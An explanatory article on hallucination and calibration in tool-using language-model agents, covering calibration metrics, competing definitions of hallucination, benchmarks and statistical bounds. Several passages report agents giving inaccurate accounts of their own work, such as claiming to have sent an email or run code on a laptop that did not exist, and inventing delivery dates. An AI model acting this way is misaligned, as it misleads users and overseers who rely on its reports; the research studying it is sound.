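# Hallucination and calibration in tool-using language-model agents

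## How an agent gets its information and what calibration means

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far, then adds one and repeats. A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a search engine, a database or a program that runs code, and reading what they return before it writes an answer. Its answers sometimes contain unsupported claims, which are stated as fact although the available evidence does not establish them. Researchers call these claims hallucinations, whether or not they are true. Calibration is how closely the confidence attached to claims matches the rate at which such claims turn out to be right. People who give an agent a task often read only the final answer, so they have little besides its wording to judge how far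 to trust it.

### One run of an agent

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer questions about orders. The agent's instructions contain today's date, 4 March, and a description of one tool, which looks up an order by its number. A customer asks where order 4471 is and when it will come. The model writes a tool call, a short structured request to look up 4471. The shop's software runs the lookup and sends back a tool return with three entries: shipped, 3 March, carrier DHL. In its final answer, the model writes that the order shipped yesterday with DHL, a German company, and will arrive by Friday.

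| Statement in the final answer | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The order shipped yesterday | The transcript (the date in the tool return and the date in the instructions) |
| The carrier is DHL | The transcript (the tool return) |
| DHL is a German company | Stored knowledge |
| The parcel will arrive by Friday | Neither |

The transcript is the full record of the run: instructions, model output, tool calls and tool returns. Observed information is what the model has seen in the instructions and tool returns. The word "yesterday" appears in neither, but observed information supports it because it follows from the two dates. Stored knowledge is what a model can state from training alone. Neither observed information nor stored knowledge supports the arrival date. The model may well have learned in training how long DHL parcels usually take, which would support a sentence about usual delivery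 times but cannot establish the day this parcel arrives, even if it does come on Friday.

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a collection of test cases for hallucination in agents, includes a very similar slip in a simulated workplace. An agent was told to ask a colleague to approve deleting several code repositories. When the colleague asked a question that the task had not covered, the agent replied "1-2 weeks", an estimate with no basis in its instructions, the history of the run or what it could currently observe.

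### Who writes which part of the transcript

In a transcript, the model generates its own messages and tool calls by predicting what comes next, and the surrounding software supplies the tool results. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own". It emits a request, other code carries out the operation, and the result is added to the conversation. When the programmer supplies the tool, the model receives a description of what the tool accepts and later the result, but never the tool's code.

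Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. The program first combines the instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's message into a prompt. It converts the prompt into tokens, the numbered word fragments that a model processes, and the model produces new tokens in response. These form either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to print a file. If it is a tool call, the program runs it, adds the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user without calling another tool.

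At each pass, the model's input includes both its own earlier output and the tool returns. Labels mark which is which, but the model receives both as tokens in one sequence. The sequence has a maximum length, the context window, and an agent may make hundreds of tool calls for one request. When the transcript grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items meant to represent the conversation. Bolin writes that in an early version the replacement was a summary written by the model itself. In that version, a figure from a database could remain in the input only as the model's restatement.

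### Where stored knowledge and tool use come from

Developers build a model in two phases. In the first, pretraining, they run the model over a large body of text and, at each position, adjust its internal numbers to give the token that came next a higher probability. This procedure does not label sentences as true or false. The model picks up facts because they help it predict text, and those facts stay as they were when training ended. The resulting base model continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of models with published training data, divides this phase into pretraining proper, a "midtraining" stage and an extension to longer texts.

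Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. It often starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Developers may then train it on pairs of responses in which one is marked as preferred, and with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and a reward strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. The stages and their order vary. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes models, lists one open model that went through these three stages in that order, another that had reinforcement learning before preference training, and a third that had reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning. Models also learn to use tools during post-training. According to *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026), early work trained models to imitate demonstrations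 of search queries, code runs and calls to other programs, and more recent work adds reinforcement learning.

The practical difference between the two kinds of information depends on the question. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on open-domain factual questions. It answered 15.5% correctly from stored knowledge alone, 34.3% with a search tool and a prompt explaining how to use it, and 43.1% after reinforcement learning on search tasks. On a set of mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy fell from 63.4% to 48.6% when the researchers only prompted it to use a code interpreter, and reached 77.0% only after training with that tool. Evidently, a model can have a tool without getting good information from it. Tools are also not meant to replace stored knowledge altogether. Anthropic advises programmers to provide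 tools for current prices or the contents of a database and to leave general-knowledge questions to the model, so an ordinary agent's answer will mix stored knowledge with information from tools.

### Calibration, discrimination and abstention

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the usual definition of calibration, which is that among all predictions made with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. In symbols, Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p, where c is the confidence and Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an agent gives ten answers at 90% confidence and six are right, its confidence exceeds its success rate by 30 percentage points, and it is overconfident at that level. Ten answers is a small sample, but if each had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, six or fewer would be right in only about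 one in eighty such batches.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses such gaps into one number. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. Let the ten answers above be the first bin, with a gap of 0.30. Let the second hold thirty answers at 50%, of which eighteen (60%) are right, a gap of 0.10. Then

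ECE = (10/40) × 0.30 + (30/40) × 0.10 = 0.075 + 0.075 = 0.15.

The agent is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other. Its average confidence and accuracy over all forty answers are both 60%, so using a single bin would give an ECE of zero. The ECE therefore depends on the choice of bins, and Lin and colleagues note that this choice can change which of two methods scores better.

The Brier score is the average of (c − Y)² over all answers, so it needs no bins. Lower is better. A wrong answer at 0.9 confidence scores 0.9² = 0.81, and a right one scores 0.1² = 0.01. The ten answers at 90% average (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81)/10 = 0.33. If the agent had put 60% on each of them, the average would have been 0.24. An agent gets its best expected score by reporting its true probability of being right, which is why developers can use the Brier score as a training signal.

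Calibrated confidence may not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, an agent that succeeds on 35% of its tasks and reports 35% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but it lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1.0. The agent that always reports 35% produces only ties, so it scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

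An agent can also separate its successes from its failures perfectly and still be badly calibrated. For example, an agent with the same 35% success rate might report 95% confidence whenever it has succeeded and 85% whenever it has failed. Its AUROC is 1.0, but its average confidence is 88.5%, far above its success rate. The Brier score, where lower is better, reflects both discrimination and calibration. Here it favours the first agent, by 0.23 to 0.47. Someone who knew the pattern could fix the second agent by relabelling its two confidence levels as 100% and 0%, but relabelling can't help the first agent because it always reports the same value.

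Abstention means declining to answer, or saying that the answer is not established. The simplest rule is to answer only when confidence reaches a threshold. For example, if an agent is given 100 questions, it might be 90% confident on 40 of them and get 36 right, and 50% confident on the other 60 and get 30 right. If it answers everything, it gets 34 wrong. With a threshold of 80%, it answers only the first 40 and gets 4 wrong, so the error rate among its answers falls from 34% to 10%, but it withholds 30 right answers. This rule depends on discrimination. An agent that reports 35% confidence on every question can only answer all of them or none. Calibration matters for choosing the threshold, because a threshold of 80% limits expected errors to one in five only if the agent's answers are right as often as its confidence implies. In the middle of a run, an agent can also search again or ask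 the user. Stopping at that point has drawbacks, because it may leave work half done or come after an action that nobody can reverse.

An agent's confidence can refer to a single step or to the whole run, and good calibration on each step does not guarantee good calibration on the run. In an example from Lin and colleagues, an agent must succeed at two steps, and each step succeeds exactly when the same coin lands heads. A confidence of 50% per step is perfectly calibrated, but multiplying the two gives 25% for a run that succeeds half the time. If the second step instead succeeds on tails, the product is still 25%, but the run never succeeds. Real steps also depend on one another, since an early misreading can spoil everything built on it. Some researchers therefore score confidence against the outcome of the entire run. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) does this, using a second language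 model to judge whether each run succeeded.

### String probability, stated confidence and tone

All these measures require a confidence value, which researchers obtain in different ways. One is to use the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer. This probability depends on the wording, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" compete for probability even though they give the same answer. It also depends heavily on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers by five open models to questions from four datasets, kept each answer fixed and changed only the preceding text. The average probability per answer token was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt under which the model had originally produced the answer, although the answers were equally correct in both cases. The ranking of answers by confidence also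 changed, with AUROC rising from 0.568 to 0.757, so a change of scale cannot explain the difference.

Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model uses to describe its chance of being right. The model generates it as text, like the rest of its output, rather than reading it from an internal measurement. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) writes it as π(c | x, r, a), meaning that the model generates the confidence c as a continuation of the question x, its reasoning r and its answer a. When Kim and Kang supplied the answers themselves and let the models write only the probability, the models gave correct answers a probability only 0.056 higher on average than plausible wrong ones. Rewording a correct answer into its standard form raised the probability by 0.114, about twice as much.

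In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) compared 23 base and post-trained models on multiple-choice questions. Post-training generally worsened the calibration of the models' answer probabilities and improved that of their stated confidence, but the answer probabilities were still better calibrated. This advantage disappeared with free-form answers, which Terranova and colleagues think is because the probability of a whole sentence reflects how fluent it is.

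Tone is also distinct from stated confidence, since a sentence such as "will arrive by Friday" can sound certain without stating any confidence. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 judge political statements as true or false, explain each verdict and give an uncertainty score. The correlation between that score, after rescaling, and the assertiveness of the explanation was only 0.3. GPT-4 is an old model, so the figure may not hold for current ones, but the distinction between tone and confidence does not depend on it. Readers also respond to surface features such as length. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found that longer explanations raised people's confidence in an answer even where the extra length did not make it more accurate. Explicit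 hedges are a better guide, but still an imprecise one. When Terranova and colleagues asked English speakers what range of probability a hedged answer conveyed, the ranges were on average 23 points wide.

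## What counts as hallucination: a false claim or an unsupported one

Researchers were using "hallucination" in two senses before language models had tools. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), the word first meant a machine translation that had nothing to do with the source sentence. Summarization researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the source document does not support, even if it is true. Once models could answer general questions without a source document, the word increasingly meant a fluent but false statement.

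The two senses can conflict. Suppose a model reads a source that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. Liu, Gangal and colleagues suggest that a summarisation researcher might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the source, but a question-answering researcher might not, because it is true. An agent's final answer draws on both tool returns and stored knowledge, so both senses apply, and the choice between them changes which answers count as failures.

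### Falsehoods

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible falsehoods". A tester can apply this definition with only a list of questions and their correct answers, and harm to users usually comes from false statements. The definition also suits mathematical analysis. Kalai and colleagues divide plausible texts into valid ones and errors, count "I don't know" as valid, and derive a lower limit on how often a model fitted to text will produce an error.

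They mention the rival definition, on which a hallucination is a statement with no grounding in the training data or the prompt, and note that their limit also applies to it. They assume the training data contain no errors, so a false statement cannot be grounded in them. Every false statement is therefore ungrounded, and ungrounded statements must be at least as common as false ones.

If a database returns the wrong price and an agent repeats it, the agent's statement is false but grounded in the transcript. An ungrounded statement can also be true, in which case a definition based on falsehood does not count it as a hallucination. In the journal article *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) avoid what they call "definitional tangles" by analysing an abstract set of errors. A theorem can leave that set unspecified,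 but anyone grading an agent's answers has to decide which ones count as errors.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues keep falsity as the test but judge it against a stated source of truth. An evaluator must first specify a reference world (a document, a database, the current state of a web page), which part of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. The evaluator then judges each claim in the output true, false or unknown, and the output is a hallucination if at least one claim is false. In one of their examples, an agent is told to click "Submit" on a payment form whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel", and it tries to click a Submit button. This is a hallucination because the action falsely implies that the page has such a button. An agent that sees the page correctly but picks a poor next step has made a planning error instead.

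The definition works poorly for agents when a claim's value is "unknown", because it does not count such a claim as a hallucination. If the shop's agent promises a parcel by Friday before the carrier has set a delivery date, the carrier's records make the promise neither true nor false, yet it misleads the customer as much as a false one would. Liu, Gangal and colleagues also want to exclude cases in which a model may know that it is uncertain but has learned to sound confident. Their formal definition cannot do this because it only compares the output with the reference world, regardless of what caused the output. The exclusion would matter a great deal because Kalai and colleagues attribute the persistence of hallucinations to rewards for guessing.

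### Unfaithful actions and misjudged steps

Clicks and database queries can't be checked against a list of correct answers as statements can, so *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang et al.) compares an agent's actions with the information in front of it. It counts an action as hallucinated if it is unfaithful to the task instructions, the history of the run, or what the agent can currently observe. In one case, an agent has to send two colleagues their new passwords. Its click to open a chat with the second colleague fails, and the screen still shows the chat with the first. The agent proceeds as if the click had worked and sends the second colleague's password to the first.

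To make such moments repeatable, Zhang and colleagues froze runs just before a risky decision and had each model generate only the next action. A second model, o4-mini, scored that action 2 if it was faithful, 0 if it was hallucinated and 1 if it was something in between, such as continuing to search aimlessly. The eleven models with complete results, which date from 2024 and 2025, hallucinated in 29% to 44% of the frozen situations. The researchers chose these situations because they tend to provoke hallucination, so the figures do not measure how often it happens in ordinary use. The judge is also imperfect, agreeing with human annotators on about 76% of a sample of 160 actions.

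Zhang and colleagues describe hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong actions, meaning those that lead to an unwanted or failed outcome, but their scoring does not always follow this description. In one test, an agent asks a colleague for the participants of a meeting, and the colleague asks which department organised it. The agent's context does not contain the answer. DeepSeek-chat replied that it was the Engineering department and scored 0, while Gemini 2.5 Flash asked the user and scored 2. The judge did not check who had organised the meeting. If it had been Engineering, DeepSeek-chat's reply would have been harmless but would still have scored 0. In this test, the benchmark therefore penalises an unsupported answer whether or not it is wrong.

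The widest definition comes from Lin, Ning and colleagues' (2025) survey, *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*. They count any "fabricated or misjudged" behaviour at any stage of an agent's work, and sort hallucinations into five types by where they arise: reasoning, execution, perception, memory, and communication with other agents. They define hallucination this broadly because a misreading at an early step can affect every later action without appearing as a statement in the final answer, so a definition limited to final answers would miss it.

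The drawback of such a broad definition is that it excludes few errors. One of the eighteen causes of hallucination that Lin, Ning and colleagues list is a poor grasp of how subtasks depend on one another, which can lead an agent to omit a necessary subtask, add a superfluous one or do subtasks in the wrong order. Liu, Gangal and colleagues would call most of these planning errors. An agent can put two steps in the wrong order even when it has an accurate view of its surroundings and makes no unfounded claim. The remedy for that is better planning, which may do nothing to stop another agent from inventing delivery dates.

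### The complaint that the word now covers everything

Mike Caulfield, who devised the SIFT method for checking online sources, objected in September 2025 to the broadening use of "hallucination". Willison (2025), in *Is the LLM response wrong, or have you just failed to iterate it?*, quotes him calling the term "nearly worthless". He says it used to describe models making up things that no one could have inferred from any source, and that people then extended it to every error and imperfect summary. His example was Google's AI search mode, which sometimes gave a wrong answer about whether a photograph showed the wartime pilot Shirley Slade. Willison points out that those answers correctly summarised web pages that were wrong. Caulfield attributes many such errors to "an investigation aborted too soon" in the subtitle of his post.

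Willison had met the same objection in December 2024, after writing that Google's AI overview had hallucinated a sequel to the film *Encanto*. The overview gave a plot, directors and a release date, all taken from a wiki where fans post ideas for films that do not exist. Readers replied that the model had only summarised what the search system gave it. Willison accepted that this was not a classic model hallucination, but still applied the word to the overview system as a whole because it made false statements about the world. The wiki does describe its contents as fan-created. If that description was in the text that reached the model, the model left out the detail showing that the film was invented, and its summary was unfaithful to the source as well as false.

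Caulfield's original sense is close to "an unsupported claim". It is narrower than the survey's definition and, unlike the falsehood definition, it excludes false statements that have a source and includes true statements that have none.

### Detecting an unsupported claim without the answer

A definition based on support needs a test that does not depend on whether the claim is true. *Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) introduces one for small artificial tasks. In each task, the model sees a table of five candidates and must say whether exactly one qualifies. One field in the table reads NOT_SUPPLIED. Under the prompt's rules, this means unknown rather than false, and the model may not make assumptions but may make one tool call to reveal the missing value. It must finish by either naming a candidate as "established" or answering "not established".

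In one case, a candidate needed YES in three fields to qualify. Lucas had all three, while Emma had two and a missing value in the third. The correct answer is "Lucas, established" if the missing value is NO, and "not established" if it is YES, because both candidates would then qualify. The model noted in its reasoning that Emma would also qualify if her missing value were YES. It then decided not to count her because the value was unconfirmed, made no tool call, and answered that Lucas was established.

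Bronder's detection rule automates this reasoning. Let V be the visible table and f(V, v) the correct answer if the missing field has the value v. A program computes f(V, v) for every legal value of v. If f(V, v) ≠ f(V, v′) for some pair of values, the missing evidence could change the answer, and any "established" answer given without it is unsupported. The program never uses the true value. Bronder also gave every visible prompt two hidden versions, one in which the unsupported answer is right and one in which it is wrong. The model cannot tell the versions apart, so it is right in the first only by luck.

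Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, gave 512 first responses to 256 prompts, two per prompt with different random seeds. It called the tool in 469 responses, answered without a call in 39, and hit the length limit in the other four. Of the 39 direct answers, 33 were unsupported claims, which is 6.4% of all responses. These 33 came from 31 prompts, and 29 of those prompts led to an unsupported claim under only one of the two seeds, so the mistake does not come from a few confusing prompts. Google's Gemma 4 called the tool all 512 times and made no unsupported claims.

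Bronder then returned to the point where each of the 33 claims had occurred and continued the conversation in three ways. The tool returns had the same format and length and differed only in one character, a code the prompt had explained.

| Tool return after the unsupported claim | Result in the 33 cases |
|---|---|
| The missing value, which rules out the answer | Qwen withdrew all 33 claims |
| The missing value, which confirms the answer | Qwen kept all 33 claims |
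| A reply that contains no value | Qwen kept all 33 claims |

Qwen might have learned to retract whenever it saw a particular letter, so Bronder rotated the meanings of the codes between prompts, and the results stayed the same for each letter. When the reply contained no value, the model still got another turn and another tool return, but it never withdrew its claim. This suggests that the new information led to the corrections in these cases, rather than the extra turn. The experiment tested only withdrawals, so it does not show whether Qwen would move from an over-cautious "not established" to a positive answer when the evidence allows one.

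In a separate experiment, Bronder turned the detection rule into an automatic check. Whenever Qwen finished with an unsupported claim, the software fetched the missing value and gave the model one more turn. Qwen made 21 unsupported claims in the 64 cases with a missing value. Ten were wrong, and scoring by accuracy alone would have missed the other 11, which happened to be right. After 21 extra calls, correct answers rose from 54 to 64 and supported answers from 43 to 64. In 32 control cases, where the table already contained everything needed, the answers stayed correct. But Bronder deliberately supplied redundant evidence in 30 of them, so they do not show how often the check would make an unnecessary call in normal use.

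The evidence is narrow. A single author ran two fixed setups on two families of synthetic tasks and has not yet released the raw records. Differences between the Qwen and Gemma results cannot be attributed to the models alone, because the prompt format, numerical compression and tool syntax also differed, and Gemma ran with sampling settings recommended for Qwen. The frequency also varied widely within one setup, with Qwen making unsupported claims in 33% of the 64 cases and 6.4% of the 512. The study does establish that a model can make such claims even when its instructions forbid them and one tool call would fix the problem.

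The detection rule works only where a program can list the possible values and compute the right answer for each. The reasoning behind it applies more widely. For example, the shop agent's "by Friday" was unsupported because the tool's output did not rule out later days.

It is harder to decide when a model's stored knowledge supports a claim. Bronder's candidates are fictitious, so everything relevant to them is in the transcript or available through the tool. A real agent may correctly add that DHL is a German company without looking it up, and it would be absurd to count that as a hallucination. But if stored knowledge can support a claim, reading the transcript isn't enough to tell whether it does. We also have to measure how reliable the model is on questions of that kind, and its reliability may differ between subjects.

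### Whether an unsupported claim is a lie

Qwen's answer about Lucas looks a little like lying, since the model had just written down the reason not to give it. To lie in the usual sense, a speaker must believe a statement is false and intend to deceive. KMWorld's *On Chat AI and BS* argues that language models don't lie, because they have no view of the world that they know to be true and no intentions. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a conceptual framework for studying AI hallucinations, likewise separates them from human misinformation, which includes deliberate falsehoods.

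Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* proposes replacing "hallucination" with "bullshit", in the philosophical sense of speech indifferent to truth. A person who hallucinates usually perceives the world well and fails on one occasion, whereas ChatGPT, on this view, never tries to represent the world and only produces text that sounds human. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made a related point when he wrote that "hallucination is all LLMs do", and that people apply the label only when the result is factually incorrect.

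These arguments suit a chatbot without tools better than an agent. The same kind of text prediction produces "shipped on 3 March" and "will arrive by Friday", but anyone reading the transcript can see that only the first repeats a tool return. Calling the second an "unsupported claim" marks that difference without attributing a belief or a motive to the model. Whether a model lied is still a meaningful question, because a charge of deception would have some basis if researchers could show that the model had information that contradicted its answer. The trace about Lucas shows only a bad inference from "unconfirmed" to "does not count", which a careless person could also make in good faith.

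### Finding the step where an error began

Bronder's tasks end after one or two turns, so it is clear where the mistake occurred, but in longer runs it often isn't. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected 693 runs by seven kinds of agent, averaging 7.6 steps, and tested whether other models could find the step that caused a wrong answer. In one run, the agent mixed up three regions called X, Y and Z in its first step, carried the mistake into a Python program, and reported the incorrect result. The program's calculation was sound, so checking only that step would not have revealed the mistake.

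Liu, Yang and colleagues call a run hallucinated if its final answer differs from the known correct one, as it did in 443 of the 693 runs. They hold responsible the earliest step that, if replaced with a correct version, would have led the run to the correct final answer. Human annotators looked for this step with the help of worked solutions, and before discussion they agreed on it 78% of the time.

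Gemini 2.5 Pro did best among thirteen models, finding the right step in 41.1% of the hallucinated runs, against 8.7% for random choice. For errors in tool use, such as a missing call or a wrong argument, the five proprietary models averaged only 11.6%. Longer runs were also harder, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3% on runs of up to five steps to 23.9% on runs of eleven or more. When GPT-5 went through the runs one step at a time, its overall accuracy rose from 32.7% to 42.7%, but it used more than three times as many tokens.

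Those models are well behind the current ones, and Liu, Yang and colleagues deliberately made the benchmark hard by removing every run on which four models had agreed about both the verdict and the step. The low scores therefore don't show how hard it is to trace an average mistake. The benchmark also uses "hallucination" in the broad sense that Caulfield dislikes. An arithmetic error counts as a "reasoning hallucination", and an incorrect user message that the agent passes along counts as a "human-interaction hallucination".

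### Three cases

The definitions classify some fairly ordinary examples differently. The first is the answer about Lucas in the version where Emma's missing value is NO, so the guess is correct. In the second, the shop's agent gives the right shipping date and adds that it has emailed the customer a confirmation, although the transcript contains no call that sends email. OpenAI's o3 did something similar when it described running code on a laptop it did not have. In the third, an agent asks a database for a year's sales, and the tool returns only 1,000 of 1,400 rows without indicating that any are missing. The agent adds up the 1,000 rows correctly and reports the total as the year's revenue.

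| What counts as hallucination | Lucky guess about Lucas | Invented email | Sum of truncated rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plausible falsehood (Kalai and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes |
| A claim that is false in a stated reference world (Liu, Gangal and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes if the reference is the database, no if it is the returned rows |
| An action unfaithful to instructions, history or observation (Zhang and colleagues) | Yes, because the instructions forbade assumptions | Yes | No |
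| A fabricated or misjudged step (Lin, Ning and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| A wrong final answer (Liu, Yang and colleagues) | No | No, if the shipping date was all the task asked for | Yes |
| An unsupported claim, true or false (Bronder) | Yes | Yes | No, unless something in the transcript points to missing rows |

Some of these verdicts are open to argument. Qwen declared Lucas "established" rather than just naming him. If we read that as a claim about the visible evidence, it is false whatever Emma's value turns out to be, and Liu, Gangal and colleagues could count it as a hallucination after all. The survey's verdict on the truncated sum is unclear because Lin, Ning and colleagues describe hallucinations as often arising within the agent's own processing, and this fault came from outside.

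The truncated sum is also the hardest case for a definition based on support. An agent that reports the total assumes that the tool returned every row, which is reasonable if nothing suggests otherwise. But if the tool's description mentions a limit of 1,000 rows and exactly 1,000 came back, the agent has seen a reason for doubt, and the total is unsupported until it checks. The definition cannot require agents to verify every tool return, because each check produces another return that would need verifying. It therefore has to allow some default trust in tools, and how much is reasonable depends on the tool and on how serious a mistake would be.

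It therefore helps to record support and truth separately. In Bronder's 64 cases before the automatic check, 43 answers were supported and correct, 11 were unsupported and correct, and 10 were unsupported and wrong. None was supported and wrong, but only because the tool always returned the true value. An unreliable tool will also lead to answers that are supported and wrong, and these need a different remedy. An agent can avoid an unsupported claim by making another call or saying that it doesn't know. Preventing a false claim based on a plausible tool return may require repairing the tool or using a second source, and training the agent to stay closer to its evidence would not help.

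## The statistical explanation: fitting text when facts have no pattern

A model can learn to make unsupported claims before it has any tools. Kalai and Vempala (2024) argue in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model that predicts text well will make false statements about certain kinds of fact, even if every sentence in its training data is true.

One of their examples is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch at Salumeria last Tuesday. People often write sentences like this, so a good predictive keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". But a program that uses the same predictions to write new sentences of this kind will nearly always describe a lunch that never happened. Language models are likewise pretrained to predict text and then used to generate it.

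The argument covers only what Kalai and Vempala call arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday or what someone ate last Tuesday, which no rule connects to the rest of the training data. The fact that 572 is smaller than 120,523 is systematic, because a model that has learned to compare numbers can get it right without having seen that pair. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for errors on systematic facts.

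### From writing statements to classifying them

Kalai and colleagues extended the argument in 2025 to cover prompts, "I don't know" answers and errors of any kind. They relate writing valid statements to an easier task, the Is-It-Valid problem, which is to classify a given statement as valid or not. The statement has a 50% chance of coming from the distribution of training text, which contains only valid statements. Otherwise, it is a plausible error, chosen uniformly at random.

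Any language model can serve as the classifier, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to call a statement valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and to call it an error otherwise. Let err be the probability that the model generates an error, and err_IIV the probability that the classifier misjudges a statement. Kalai and colleagues prove that

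err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ.

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at the threshold, which is the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of training text above it.

To see where the factor of two comes from, suppose an error lies above the threshold, so the classifier wrongly accepts it. The test presents this error with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|, more than twice as often. Now suppose that 30% of training text consists of valid statements below the threshold, which the classifier wrongly rejects. The test presents these statements 15% of the time. A calibrated model must also put about 30% of its own output below the threshold, and nearly all of that output must be errors, because there are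 few valid statements and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The model therefore generates these errors about twice as often as the test presents the wrongly rejected statements.

Birthdays show what the inequality does and does not rule out. Suppose that the training data never mention the birthdays of a large group of people, and that text about such people always gives a date. For each person, one date is correct and 364 are wrong, and "I don't know" also counts as valid. The classifier is wrong half the time for each of the following three models, but the models' own error rates differ.

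| What the model says about each person | Miscalibration δ | Lower bound on error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 365 dates, chosen at random | 0 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| Always 7 March | 0.997 | None (the formula gives a negative number) | 0.997 |
| Always "I don't know" | 1 | None (the formula gives a negative number) | 0 |

The calibrated model has to make errors. The other two escape the bound, but only the one that abstains escapes the errors.

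### Why pretraining favours calibration

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log p̂(x) over training text, where p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives to x. The loss is low when the model gives that text high probability. Kalai and colleagues multiply every probability above the threshold by a factor s, rescale so that the total is still one, and show that the slope of the loss at s = 1 has magnitude δ. If 80% of the model's output lies above the threshold but only 70% of training text does, δ is 0.10, and shrinking those probabilities slightly would lower the loss. Training that keeps searching for a lower loss should find such a simple improvement, so δ should end up small. This is a weak form of calibration, since it concerns a single threshold. A model that had learned nothing about language and gave every string the same probability would also have a δ of zero.

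*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measured a related form of calibration in more than 650 evaluations. Each model answered every question 50 times, and its confidence was the share of answers in the largest group with the same meaning. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including very small ones, but many post-trained models were overconfident. In one model family, the base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a version that also had preference training. This fits the theory, because pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both minimise cross-entropy and preference training does not.

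Step-by-step reasoning also spoiled calibration on mathematics problems, even in base models. Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by arguing that a model can learn to adjust its confidence in an answer only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give that answer. On a hard problem it usually can't. The calibration premise therefore looks sound for base models that give short answers, but much less so for agents, which have gone through post-training and often reason at length before answering.

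### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues' Arbitrary Facts theorem turns the general inequality into a number that someone with the training data could calculate. In the theorem's setting, each prompt has one correct answer, drawn at random from a list, independently of the answers to other prompts. Training text either gives the correct answer or says "I don't know".

How often a model must err then depends on how much of the world's text concerns facts that the training data left out. A method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 estimates this share from the facts that appear exactly once. Suppose a sample contains ten birthday notices: four for Ann, three for Ben, and one each for Cleo, Dev and Eve. If we remove one notice at random, its subject will be missing from the other nine only if the notice was Cleo's, Dev's or Eve's, which happens three times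 in ten. By the same reasoning, the next notice has roughly a 30% chance of being about someone new. This fraction is the singleton rate, sr, defined as the number of prompts that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by the number of training examples, N.

The theorem states that, with a probability of at least 99%, any training method produces a model for which

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

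where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to prompt c. Let the singleton rate be 0.20, with 364 wrong dates per person and perfect calibration (δ = 0). For a million training examples, the bound is

0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.1179 ≈ 0.08,

and for a hundred million it is

0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 ≈ 0.18.

The third term allows for bad luck in sampling. It shrinks as the sample grows, so the guaranteed minimum error rate moves closer to the singleton rate, though the model itself does not get worse with more data. With only 100,000 examples, the term would be 0.33 and the bound would be uninformative. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can achieve about the minimum error rate the bound allows. With 100 million examples, one exists whose error rate is at most about 0.201.

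That model memorises every answer in its training data and picks at random for people it has never seen, so it gets Cleo, Dev and Eve right. Singletons matter in the theorem because they indicate how many facts are missing from the training data. The theorem does not require the model to get the singletons themselves wrong. A real model may also forget facts it saw only once, which would add errors.

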